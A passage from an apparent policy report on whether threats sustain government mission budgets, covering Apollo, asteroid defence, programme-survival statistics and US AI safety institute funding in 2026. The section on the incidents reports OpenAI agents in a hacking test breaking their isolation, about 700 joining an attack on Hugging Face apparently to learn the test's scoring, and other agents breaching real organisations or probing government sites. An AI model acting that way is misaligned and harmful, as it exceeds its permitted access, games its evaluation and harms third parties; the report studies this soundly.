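| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Chelyabinsk, in the fifth month |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | Plan to move a small asteroid near the Moon |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress adds money for DART |
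| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Congress adds more for DART |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | White House requests DART |

The asteroid budget doubled in the fiscal year after the Chelyabinsk explosion, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled that request before the meteor arrived. The first request it could have written afterwards, for fiscal 2015, was half a million dollars lower than the year before.

Dreier explains the growth in funding for NASA's asteroid search by how the search could help other parts of the agency. After a review in 2009, the Obama administration cancelled a Moon programme and chose an asteroid as a destination for astronauts. In its fiscal 2011 request, NASA justified a larger search partly because astronauts might visit the asteroids it found. Three years later NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robot would tow a small asteroid into lunar orbit for astronauts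 to explore. NASA needed to find a suitable asteroid, so it asked for twice as much money for the search. SpaceNews also links the first increase to that mission, though Dreier's table shows that funding had started to rise earlier.

The next jump in the asteroid budget came mostly from DART, which made up about 86% of the growth between 2016 and 2019. DART was a mission to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid to see whether the impact would change its path, which it did in 2022. Congress began to pay for DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which would manage the mission, was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to follow it.

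Dreier works for The Planetary Society, which campaigns for asteroid defence, and he infers motives from timing and the wording of budget documents. But the timing is hard to explain another way, because scientists knew no more about the danger in 2010 than in 2005, although they did have a new expert report on how to spend the money.

Since then, most of the budget has gone to a spacecraft. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows $296.7 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2024, of which $255.7 million was for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can find dark asteroids and those approaching from the direction of the Sun. The remaining $41.0 million was almost exactly what the whole programme received in 2014, without adjusting for inflation.

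That $41 million is still about 11 times the 2009 budget. NASA had justified the money by the Asteroid Redirect Mission, but the funding continued after the agency dropped that mission in 2017. This fits the ratchet theory, though the increase was tiny compared with the rest of NASA's budget and few people had any reason to oppose it.

NASA missed the 2020 target. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that by April 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of the objects that Congress wanted found, up from 24% in 2014. One full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office. A funding shortage had delayed NEO Surveyor from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

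This happened even though six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. The auditors also found that the programme had competed poorly against exploration missions because many scientists ranked work with a practical purpose below missions driven by curiosity.

NASA projected in 2025 that planetary defence funding would fall from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81.0 million in fiscal 2028, when the telescope is finished. Such a fall is normal at the end of a large project, but NASA has no follow-on mission. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the planetary defence office cannot write a credible long-term plan without knowing how much money to expect, and senior managers cannot justify the money without a detailed plan. If the projection holds, the 2028 budget will still be about 20 times that of 2009, with nearly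 half of it going to operate the telescope.

Missions near completion are fairly safe for now. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for fiscal 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, found that the White House still wanted to fund it in 2027, along with other science missions close to launch, despite proposing deep cuts to the rest of NASA's science. A spacecraft that could study the asteroid Apophis after it passes close to Earth in 2029 has been less secure. Kiraly (2026), in *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill*, reported in May that the White House had proposed cancelling it and that the House committee's bill would protect it.

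### The five programmes compared

| Programme | Did the threat persist? | Was there a finish line? | Who gained? | Did spending stay above its old level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany and Japan lost the war; the Soviet Union became the new rival | Yes, a working bomb | The Army, then weapons laboratories, contractors and plant towns | Yes. It fell to about a quarter of its peak, then passed the peak in real terms during the Korean War |
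| Apollo | The Soviet Union remained a rival, but the United States took the lead | Yes, a landing by the end of 1969 | Contractors, NASA centres and their districts, mainly until the landing | Apollo ended; NASA's budget settled far below its peak but well above its 1960 level |
| Energy research | Oil became cheap by 1986 and expensive again after 2004 | No, several goals in partial conflict | Laboratories and energy companies | Uncertain. It fell 81% from 1978 to 1998, then recovered part of the loss |
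| Biodefence and pandemics | Yes for epidemics; less clear for attacks | No | Researchers, drug companies, health departments and hospitals | Yes in total, about 11 times higher by 2014, but grants to states and hospitals shrank |
| Asteroid search | Yes, unchanged | Partly, 90% of large objects | Human spaceflight planners, one laboratory in Maryland, observatories | Yes, by a wide margin, though most of the recent money is for one telescope |

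The asteroid search is the clearest evidence that a continuing danger is not enough to keep money coming. The danger did not change between 2005 and 2019, so it cannot explain why the budget was tiny for five years and then grew fortyfold. The most dramatic event of the period cannot explain this either, because it came after the decision that people tend to credit to it.

In energy, by contrast, the receding threat does seem to have contributed to the fall in the budget. The budget did not rise with oil prices after 2004, which suggests that funding lost when a threat recedes does not automatically return when the threat does.

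A clear end date explains which programmes Congress protects along the way better than it explains which budgets last. Apollo's funding was safe until the landing, and NEO Surveyor's has been fairly safe as its launch approaches, while programmes without a visible date, such as hospital preparedness, are easier to trim a little each year. But the atomic bomb project had an end point and its budget recovered, whereas energy research had none and lost four fifths of its money.

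Spending seems to have lasted best where a programme served a second purpose. Atomic weapons production served the Cold War, the biodefence programmes that held steady also paid for ordinary medical research, and the asteroid search grew when it was useful to astronauts and to a laboratory that needed work. Energy research might have had the same advantage if it had produced technologies that companies wanted to buy at 1986 prices. This pattern is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to find a second purpose for any programme that survived. The hospital grants also had one, since they were meant for every kind of disaster, and Congress still let them shrink.

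Five cases cannot settle which condition matters most, especially since these five come to mind because they were famous or unusually successful at getting money. Several causes also acted at the same time in nearly every case, as the oil price, the recession and the change of president did in the early 1980s. Some table entries are also debatable. A historian who thought détente had ended the space race would write that Apollo's threat had gone, and anyone who counted only hospital and state grants would put biodefence among the budgets that fell.

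## Statistical studies of which programmes survive and what voters reward

Besides famous missions, political scientists have studied hundreds of ordinary programmes and thousands of county election results. Samples this large let them separate causes statistically but leave out most of the detail about any single programme.

### Programmes and the Congress that inherits them

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied what happens to federal programmes after Congress creates them. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the research covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. Howell said it was a misconception that programmes are basically immortal once enacted.

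They compared the party make-up of each sitting Congress with that of the Congress that had passed the programme, and found that the more the two differed, the more likely cuts and terminations became. They attribute this to later members inheriting programmes they did not choose. Terminations rose sharply in 1981, for example, the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when Republicans had just won control of the Senate.

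This fits the history of energy research, whose budget shrank under Reagan, but not that of Apollo. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress throughout Apollo, and the president who made most of the cut for fiscal 1967 was a Democrat, like Kennedy. The study measures party membership, so it cannot detect a change of priorities within a party, such as the one the Vietnam War caused. A change of party control also tends to coincide with other changes, such as the recession of the early 1980s.

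Agencies show a similar pattern. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that the government had terminated 62% of the agencies it created after 1946, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995, soon after Republicans won both chambers. They presented the closure as a saving, but many of them resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

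### Agencies judged by rare failures

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to ask at what age an agency is most at risk. Anthony Downs, the economist behind the issue-attention cycle, had argued in 1967 that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and gets safer as it gains allies. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that the risk would start near zero, rise to a peak and then fall.

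They derived this from a model of how a politician learns about an agency. The politician creates it without knowing how reliable it will be. Good work is almost invisible, because the press seldom reports it and constituents seldom write in to praise it. The politician therefore learns mostly from rare bad events, in which the agency either fails at a task or acts against the politician's wishes. These events arrive at random, at an average rate that differs from agency to agency (a Poisson process), and each one costs the politician something. The politician in effect keeps a running score:

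S(t) = z₀ + Z(t) − λt

Z(t) is the total cost of the agency's failures and defections up to age t, λ is the cost per year that the average agency imposes, and z₀ is the starting point. A quiet year lowers the score and a scandal raises it. The best policy is to close the agency the first time its score passes a threshold:

g* = α / [π(λπ − α)] + C

C is the cost of closing the agency, α is its combined rate of failures and defections, and π is larger when a typical failure costs less. The fraction is the value of waiting. Closing an agency is practically irreversible, so the politician should wait until the score is some way above C. A new agency has not had time to build up a high score, so its risk of closure starts near zero. Over the following years, bad agencies pass the threshold and are closed, and the agencies that remain are mostly those that rarely fail.

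To test this, Carpenter and Lewis studied 398 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 227 of them (57%) by the end of 1997. That is lower than Lewis's 62%, probably because they left out agencies that were meant to be temporary. The risk of termination did rise and then fall, but the estimated peak is at about five years in the raw data, between five and twelve in the fitted curves, and at twelve in the paper's conclusion.

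They also estimated how much various conditions multiply an agency's risk of termination in a given year. The table converts the coefficients of one of their models into multipliers.

| Condition | Risk of termination, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| The agency dates from a government wholly controlled by the other party, compared with one from the ruling party's own | About 3.5 |
| War | About 2.6 |
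| Republican president | About 2 |
| The president's party also controls Congress | About 1.6 |
| A budget surplus larger by $100 billion (1995 dollars) | About 1.5 |
| Congress created the agency by law, compared with a president's executive order | About 0.35 |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

The result on surpluses is surprising, because politicians usually justify closing an agency as a way to save money. But closing one costs money at first, in severance pay, transferred duties and concessions to the agency's defenders, so governments that are short of money put it off. The estimated effect of surpluses shrank when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one of the three models it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

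Two of the study's limits matter for mission budgets. Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether terminations follow soon after failures, so they infer the learning from the shape of the curve. They concede that the curve would look the same if an agency's original backers lost power in its early years and the agency then found new ones. They also counted only formal terminations, so an agency that loses most of its money but keeps its name counts as a survivor. When an agency is formally terminated, the government usually gives its work to another agency.

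Their account also suggests that a disaster can harm the agency that was supposed to prevent it. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after a costly crisis among the savings institutions it oversaw, and divided its regulatory duties among three other bodies. Politicians may treat a disaster as evidence that the people working to prevent it failed, although advocates of prevention usually expect it to bring those people more money.

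### How quiet years lower an estimate of danger

Governments can learn about a danger much as they learn about an agency. The example below is illustrative and does not come from Carpenter and Lewis, whose model is about when to close an agency.

Suppose officials believe that a certain kind of disaster happens about 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, but are far from sure. Statisticians can express this as a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 10, which has a mean of 1/10. Loosely, it gives the officials' belief the same weight as having watched for ten years and seen one disaster. After k disasters in t years, their new estimate is

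(1 + k) / (10 + t)

| What happens | Estimated disasters per year |
|---|---|
| Starting belief | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| A disaster in the first year | 2/11 = 0.182 |
| Ten quiet years after that | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| For comparison: eleven years with no disaster at all | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| For comparison: disasters in the first and eleventh years | 3/21 = 0.143 |

A budget that followed this estimate would rise by 82% after the disaster, then fall by nearly half over the next ten years. Nobody in the example forgets the disaster or loses interest in it, so a budget that falls during quiet years is weak evidence of the fading attention that Downs described. The final estimate is still twice what it would have been without the disaster. A second disaster would reverse a little over half of the fall.

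The size of the jump depends on how much officials already know. If their starting belief were as firm as one based on ten disasters in a hundred years, the first disaster would raise their estimate only from 0.100 to 0.109. A first incident therefore changes opinions most when the danger is new and poorly understood, but that is also when quiet years reverse the change fastest.

A quiet period may be the result of a preventive programme. Suppose that after the first disaster the government starts a programme that stops half of all later ones. Ten quiet years then provide only as much evidence about the underlying danger as five quiet years without the programme, and the estimate should be 2/16 = 0.125, which is still above the starting belief. If the programme stops nine disasters in ten, the estimate should be 2/12 = 0.167. Officials who ignore this effect will conclude that the danger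 has mostly passed and may cut the programme that was containing it. The effect is hard to allow for, because ten quiet years look the same whether the programme works or the danger was small to begin with.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether governments win votes by spending money before or after natural disasters. They combined presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and similar events. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control and planning for hurricanes. They then estimated an equation of this form for each county and election:

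vote = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote

The vote is the percentage won by the president's party. Damage and spending are logarithms of per-person amounts over the three years before the election. The county effect controls for anything permanent about a place, such as its exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect controls for national conditions. So the estimates compare changes in one county with changes in others at the same election.

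Voters rewarded relief spending, and an increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Slow completion does not seem to explain this, because voters also did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term. They gave no more credit for large preparedness projects than for small ones.

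Healy and Malhotra found more support for another explanation. When they split relief into direct payments and collective goods such as debris removal, voters rewarded only the direct payments. Preparedness spending consists mostly of collective goods. Some of it went directly to recipients, but the estimate for that part is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

### The return on preparedness

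They also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per term, so the reduction came to about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar spent. They then added benefits from later terms, because flood defences last longer than one term. Assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation, this raised the return to about $15 per dollar.

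The estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 within one term, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so if the government funded the most urgent work first, the next project would return less. Places also tend to get preparedness money after an unusually bad disaster, when damage would probably have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra reduced this problem by controlling for earlier damage, which lowered the main estimate from 0.134% to 0.106%, but they may not have eliminated it.

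Despite these returns, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Relief spending, unlike preparedness spending, went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the shift towards relief came partly from criticism of the government's failure to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. These focusing events produced money, but they led the agency to improve its response more than its prevention.

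### Disputes over the voting evidence

Healy and Malhotra cite independent support for the relief result from Chen's work on the 2004 Florida hurricanes. Chen estimated that a vote for President George W. Bush cost about $21,000 of relief in politically moderate precincts and about $7,000 in Republican ones, while relief won no votes in Democratic precincts. The average of $27,000 may therefore hide large differences between places.

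Critics dispute that such results prove voters irrational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg show in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside politicians' control can affect elections even if every voter is rational, because voters can learn about the incumbent from them. By the same logic, a voter learns something about the government's competence by watching it handle a flood, but very little from a levee that no flood has tested. Politicians have the same incentive under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Published inspections and independent tests might help a programme win credit if voters lack information, but better information will not change much if voters care little about the future.

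*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, disputes the result on preparedness more directly, arguing that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness and could improve their chances of re-election by funding it. The brief and the county results could both be right, because voters can favour preparedness without knowing which politician funded it. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether preparedness would win votes if people heard about it.

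### Consequences for spending on prevention

These studies measure different things in different samples, so their estimates cannot be combined into a forecast. But together they suggest that good evidence of value is not enough to keep a preventive programme funded. By the best available estimate, preparedness returned several dollars for each one spent. Yet the government spent less on it per person in the 2004 election cycle than in the 1988 one, excluding firefighting grants made mostly because of terrorism.

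A preventive programme is also likely to face a change of party control before it is well established. If the risk of termination peaks between five and twelve years, most new agencies will still be in that period when a new president takes office, and the danger is greatest when the opposing party wins both the presidency and Congress. A founding law seems to help a good deal, but Carpenter and Lewis cannot fully separate its effect from the reasons Congress passed it, since agencies with broad support are more likely to get one.

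Healy and Malhotra's result on direct payments implies that money reaching identifiable recipients may also be safer from cuts. Pandemic budgets partly fit this pattern, since companies that develop vaccines kept more of their federal funding than state and local health departments did. This is a reason to expect politicians to favour prevention that pays identifiable recipients, whether or not it prevents the most harm.

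### Why large missions may behave differently

Ordinary programmes are an uncertain guide to something like Apollo, partly because they are much smaller. Apollo averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, about 36 times what the country spent on preparedness in Healy and Malhotra's data. That preparedness spending came to about a dollar per American over three years, which few people could have noticed. The finding that voters ignored it is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a programme that takes 2% of the federal budget. Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's starting budget made no measurable difference to its survival, but they knew the budgets of only 229 agencies, and few, if any, of those can have been on Apollo's scale.

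The samples also leave out many of the cases most like missions. Carpenter and Lewis excluded temporary agencies and research institutions, which removes the bodies most like a wartime project with a deadline. Berry, Burden and Howell began with programmes created in 1971, when Apollo's spending was already falling sharply. Large missions also distribute money differently from flood control, since the jobs that NASA's contracts brought to many states were closer to the direct payments that voters rewarded.

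The greatest difficulty is that an agency can survive even when its funding does not. NASA, which Congress created in 1958, would count as a survivor in Carpenter and Lewis's data despite deep budget cuts after 1965. A prevention agency could likewise last for decades with too little money to do its job.

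## Government AI safety budgets before and after the incidents of 2026

No government has yet given AI safety a mission budget, but several have set up small institutes to test advanced AI models. These institutes faced their first public alarm in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had attacked another company. The American institute's funding records run from well before the disclosure to more than four months after it, so they allow a small test of whether funding rises after an incident.

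### The institutes founded since 2023

The British government was the first to commit substantial funding. In 2023 it gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) that November. No AI disaster had prompted this funding. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and committed £240 million to it. Its budget is now about £66 million a year.

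President Joe Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mainly works on measurement and technical standards. Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The companies' cooperation with it has always been voluntary.

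Japan, Singapore and Canada opened institutes in 2024. Canada's began with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year.

The American centre's funding has stayed the same through two changes of name and a change of president. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two years before. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the instructions that accompany the 2026 law provide "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it for the centre, which means the centre has no guaranteed minimum.

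### What was already planned before July

In its April 2026 budget request, about three months before the alarm, the White House had asked to raise the centre's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $28 million, up from $11 million. The difference between the two totals is close to the $0.947 million that the committee lists separately as adjustments. The $11 million starting figure is $1 million above the ceiling in the 2026 instructions, and neither source explains why.

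The increase would have paid for 34 new posts. Of the new money, $11 million was for testing the abilities, weaknesses and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million was for research on the most advanced models and publishing the results. The stated purposes included "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and safety from accidents was not prominent among them. The centre's budget may have been growing because its work served another goal, as happened with the asteroid search.

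The government would have taken this money from other research. In the NIST programme that covers emerging technologies, AI would have gained $17 million while quantum research lost $28 million and biotechnology lost $19 million. NIST as a whole would have lost $993 million, more than half its budget. About two thirds of that cut would have come from ending one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026.

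Groups outside government had also begun to lobby. On 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other advocacy groups, companies and universities sent House appropriators *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the centre. The signatories named no sum and based their case mainly on American competitiveness and technological leadership. Most of them would not lose a contract or a job if the centre's budget stayed flat, and policy feedback theory suggests that supporters with so little at stake are unlikely to help it much.

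In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law. The centre had rested on executive-branch decisions, and Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies founded by statute had about a third of the closure risk of other agencies. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question to delay the bill.

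At the same session, the House Science Committee gave the centre more duties but left the funding for later. Its list of amendments shows that members added, by voice vote, an assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. They also added work on standards for agents and on methods for explaining how models reach their answers. Even the $20 million would only be an authorization, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

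The House Appropriations Committee, which does provide money, had meanwhile cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which pay for the centre. Gates and Szakal's slides of 16 June show that funding falling 14% in the House bill, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. The committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut at $119 million. The slides give no separate House figure for the centre, so they don't show whether the committee had accepted the White House's increase.

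### The incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for other developers. In an independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

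Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests its staff had set up incorrectly. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

These events partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and pointed to worse harm that might come later. But the harm fell on computer systems, so there was much less to photograph than after an oil spill, and the public learned of it from the companies' own statements and from technical investigations.

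### The political response

Within a day, at a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the loss of control at OpenAI "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". He now thought the centre would need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed it could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test advanced models earn far more in private companies. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said at the June session that she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

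The White House's own response relied on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing". In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. The White House's statement about the force mentioned continued American leadership but did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

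The main proposals in Congress would regulate companies. The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 10 November, would require developers to submit powerful models for review before release, according to MeriTalk. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary version. The reviews would take 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) would do the reviews, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations. If the bill passed, much of the new work, and presumably some of the money, could go to the NSA instead of CAISSI.

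Another proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, was revising in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to assess the causes of future incidents for Congress.

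In the midterm elections of 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote. The question combined two subjects, so it is hard to know how many of these voters were thinking of runaway agents and how many of their electricity bills. Incoming chairs promised to investigate AI companies, but some of them lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. This resistance fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, in which a subject that reaches the leaders of Congress threatens the committees that used to handle it.

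A few of these bills would meet Birkland's test for learning, because a mandatory review or audit could plausibly reduce the danger that the incidents revealed. The hearings, the caucus and the accord would not meet it on their own.

### Whether money followed

By 8 November the centre still had $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

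Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and possibly more money. By then OpenAI, whose agents had caused the alarm, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more support and funding.

The table lists the sums that officials and legislators have attached to the American centre.

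| Source of the figure | Date | Yearly amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | Up to $10 million | Law |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $27–28 million | Request |
| House bill establishing the centre | June 2026 | $20 million | Approved by committee; would authorize, not provide |
| Obernolte's amendment | June 2026 | $100 million | Withdrawn |
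| Obernolte's estimate at the hearing | July 2026 | Close to $100 million | Opinion |

Only the last figure comes from after OpenAI's disclosure, and it is the same as Obernolte's June figure. If Congress grants the $27 million, people may credit the incidents for it, as they credited the Chelyabinsk meteor for an increase NASA had already requested.

The money had not come, partly because Congress had not enacted any regular spending bills. None of the twelve annual bills had become law by 30 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. The continuing resolution that Trump signed on 2 September ran to 11 December. Congress had not replaced it as of 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

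Another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Trapnell quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, saying in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills. Some Democrats wanted an extension into February, while the White House wanted one to 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* and International Business Times UK, the White House requested exceptions that included $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes. Unless the final law makes an exception for CAISSI, its 34 new posts will have to wait.

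NIST could not easily have moved money to the centre on its own, either. The 2026 law lets agencies shift funds between activities only under set procedures, and the appropriations committees must approve reductions to a listed programme. The $10 million ceiling is another obstacle.

The budget calendar only partly explains why CAISSI had received no increase, because Congress has acted much faster after other shocks. It approved money for bioterrorism defence about three months after the anthrax letters, and for Ebola a month after Obama asked for it. By early December 2026, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and the stopgap law that Congress passed six weeks after the disclosure had not raised CAISSI's allocation. However, the anthrax letters had killed five people, and a president had asked for the money. The record to early December shows no similar request from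 Trump for CAISSI.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's drafts of 12 November were the first spending bills drafted late enough to take the incidents into account. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields it supports at NIST and two other agencies, but only as part of a general effort to improve competitiveness. The committee's bill for the Department of Homeland Security recommends $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal networks and services such as water and electricity. That is about $77 million (3%) more than in 2026, which would do little more than cover inflation. At least $5 million would pay for automated security tests that use AI. Neither chamber's bills provide any money until both chambers agree and the president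 signs.

Larger increases were proposed for work that the incidents did not involve. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would give $414 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026) shows that the White House had asked in April for an increase of $215 million, which would nearly double the bureau's budget. That increase is more than 20 times CAISSI's budget. The bureau oversees many goods besides chips, but the request suggests that, even before any agent had attacked anyone, rivalry with China was a better argument for funding than the chance of an accident.

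The government was also spending far more on using AI than on testing it. The $5 billion pledged in July for AI in government-backed science was 500 times the centre's yearly budget. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its defence plans.

This evidence covers only a few months and a single budget cycle. The White House will send its fiscal 2028 request, the first prepared after the incidents, in early 2027. If the centre's budget rises then, it will be hard to tell whether the incidents or the election caused the increase, because Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027 and, in Kingdon's theory, either could open a new policy window. Lack of money also may not have been the centre's main problem. It had no permanent director and the public could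 no longer read its work, so it might have struggled to spend $27 million well.

### Apollo's share of the economy today

Apollo peaked at 0.4% of GDP. If US GDP is roughly $31 trillion, the same share today would be

0.004 × $31 trillion = $124 billion a year

Dividing by CAISI's $10 million gives 12,400. This ratio depends on the measure used, so the next table repeats the calculation with other measures. It assumes federal outlays of about $7 trillion, British GDP of about £3 trillion, and American GDP of about $540 billion in 1960. Dreier's estimate of spending in Apollo's peak year is in recent prices, so it needs none of these assumptions.

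| Measure | Equivalent today | Multiple of CAISSI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's peak share of federal outlays (2.2%) | $154 billion | 15,400 |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP (0.4%) | $124 billion | 12,400 |
| Apollo's peak year after inflation | $42 billion | 4,200 |
| Apollo's share of GDP in fiscal 1960 (0.011%) | $3.4 billion | 340 |
| UK AISI's share of British GDP (0.002%) | $680 million | 68 |
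| Obernolte's proposal for the centre | $100 million | 10 |

The 1960 row is the fairest comparison with an institute at an early stage. In that fiscal year Apollo consisted mostly of studies and early rocket work, and the president had not yet committed the country to a landing. Even then it took about 340 times as large a share of the economy as CAISI does now. The British government spends many times more than the United States on the same task, but its spending is still far below Apollo's scale.

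These sums are not estimates of what AI safety testing needs. Apollo had to build rockets, launch sites and spacecraft, while a testing institute mostly needs skilled people, computing power and access to AI companies' models. The April request works out at about $470,000 per new post, which must cover more than salaries. At that rate, Obernolte's $100 million would pay for about 210 posts. Apollo's peak share of GDP would pay for more than 260,000, far more than the number of people who know how to test advanced AI models. A research programme that built its own large computers could spend much more, as the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure suggests. That request is larger than Apollo's peak year after inflation, although the Pentagon would probably spend the money over several years.

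## Whether an AI incident would bring lasting money

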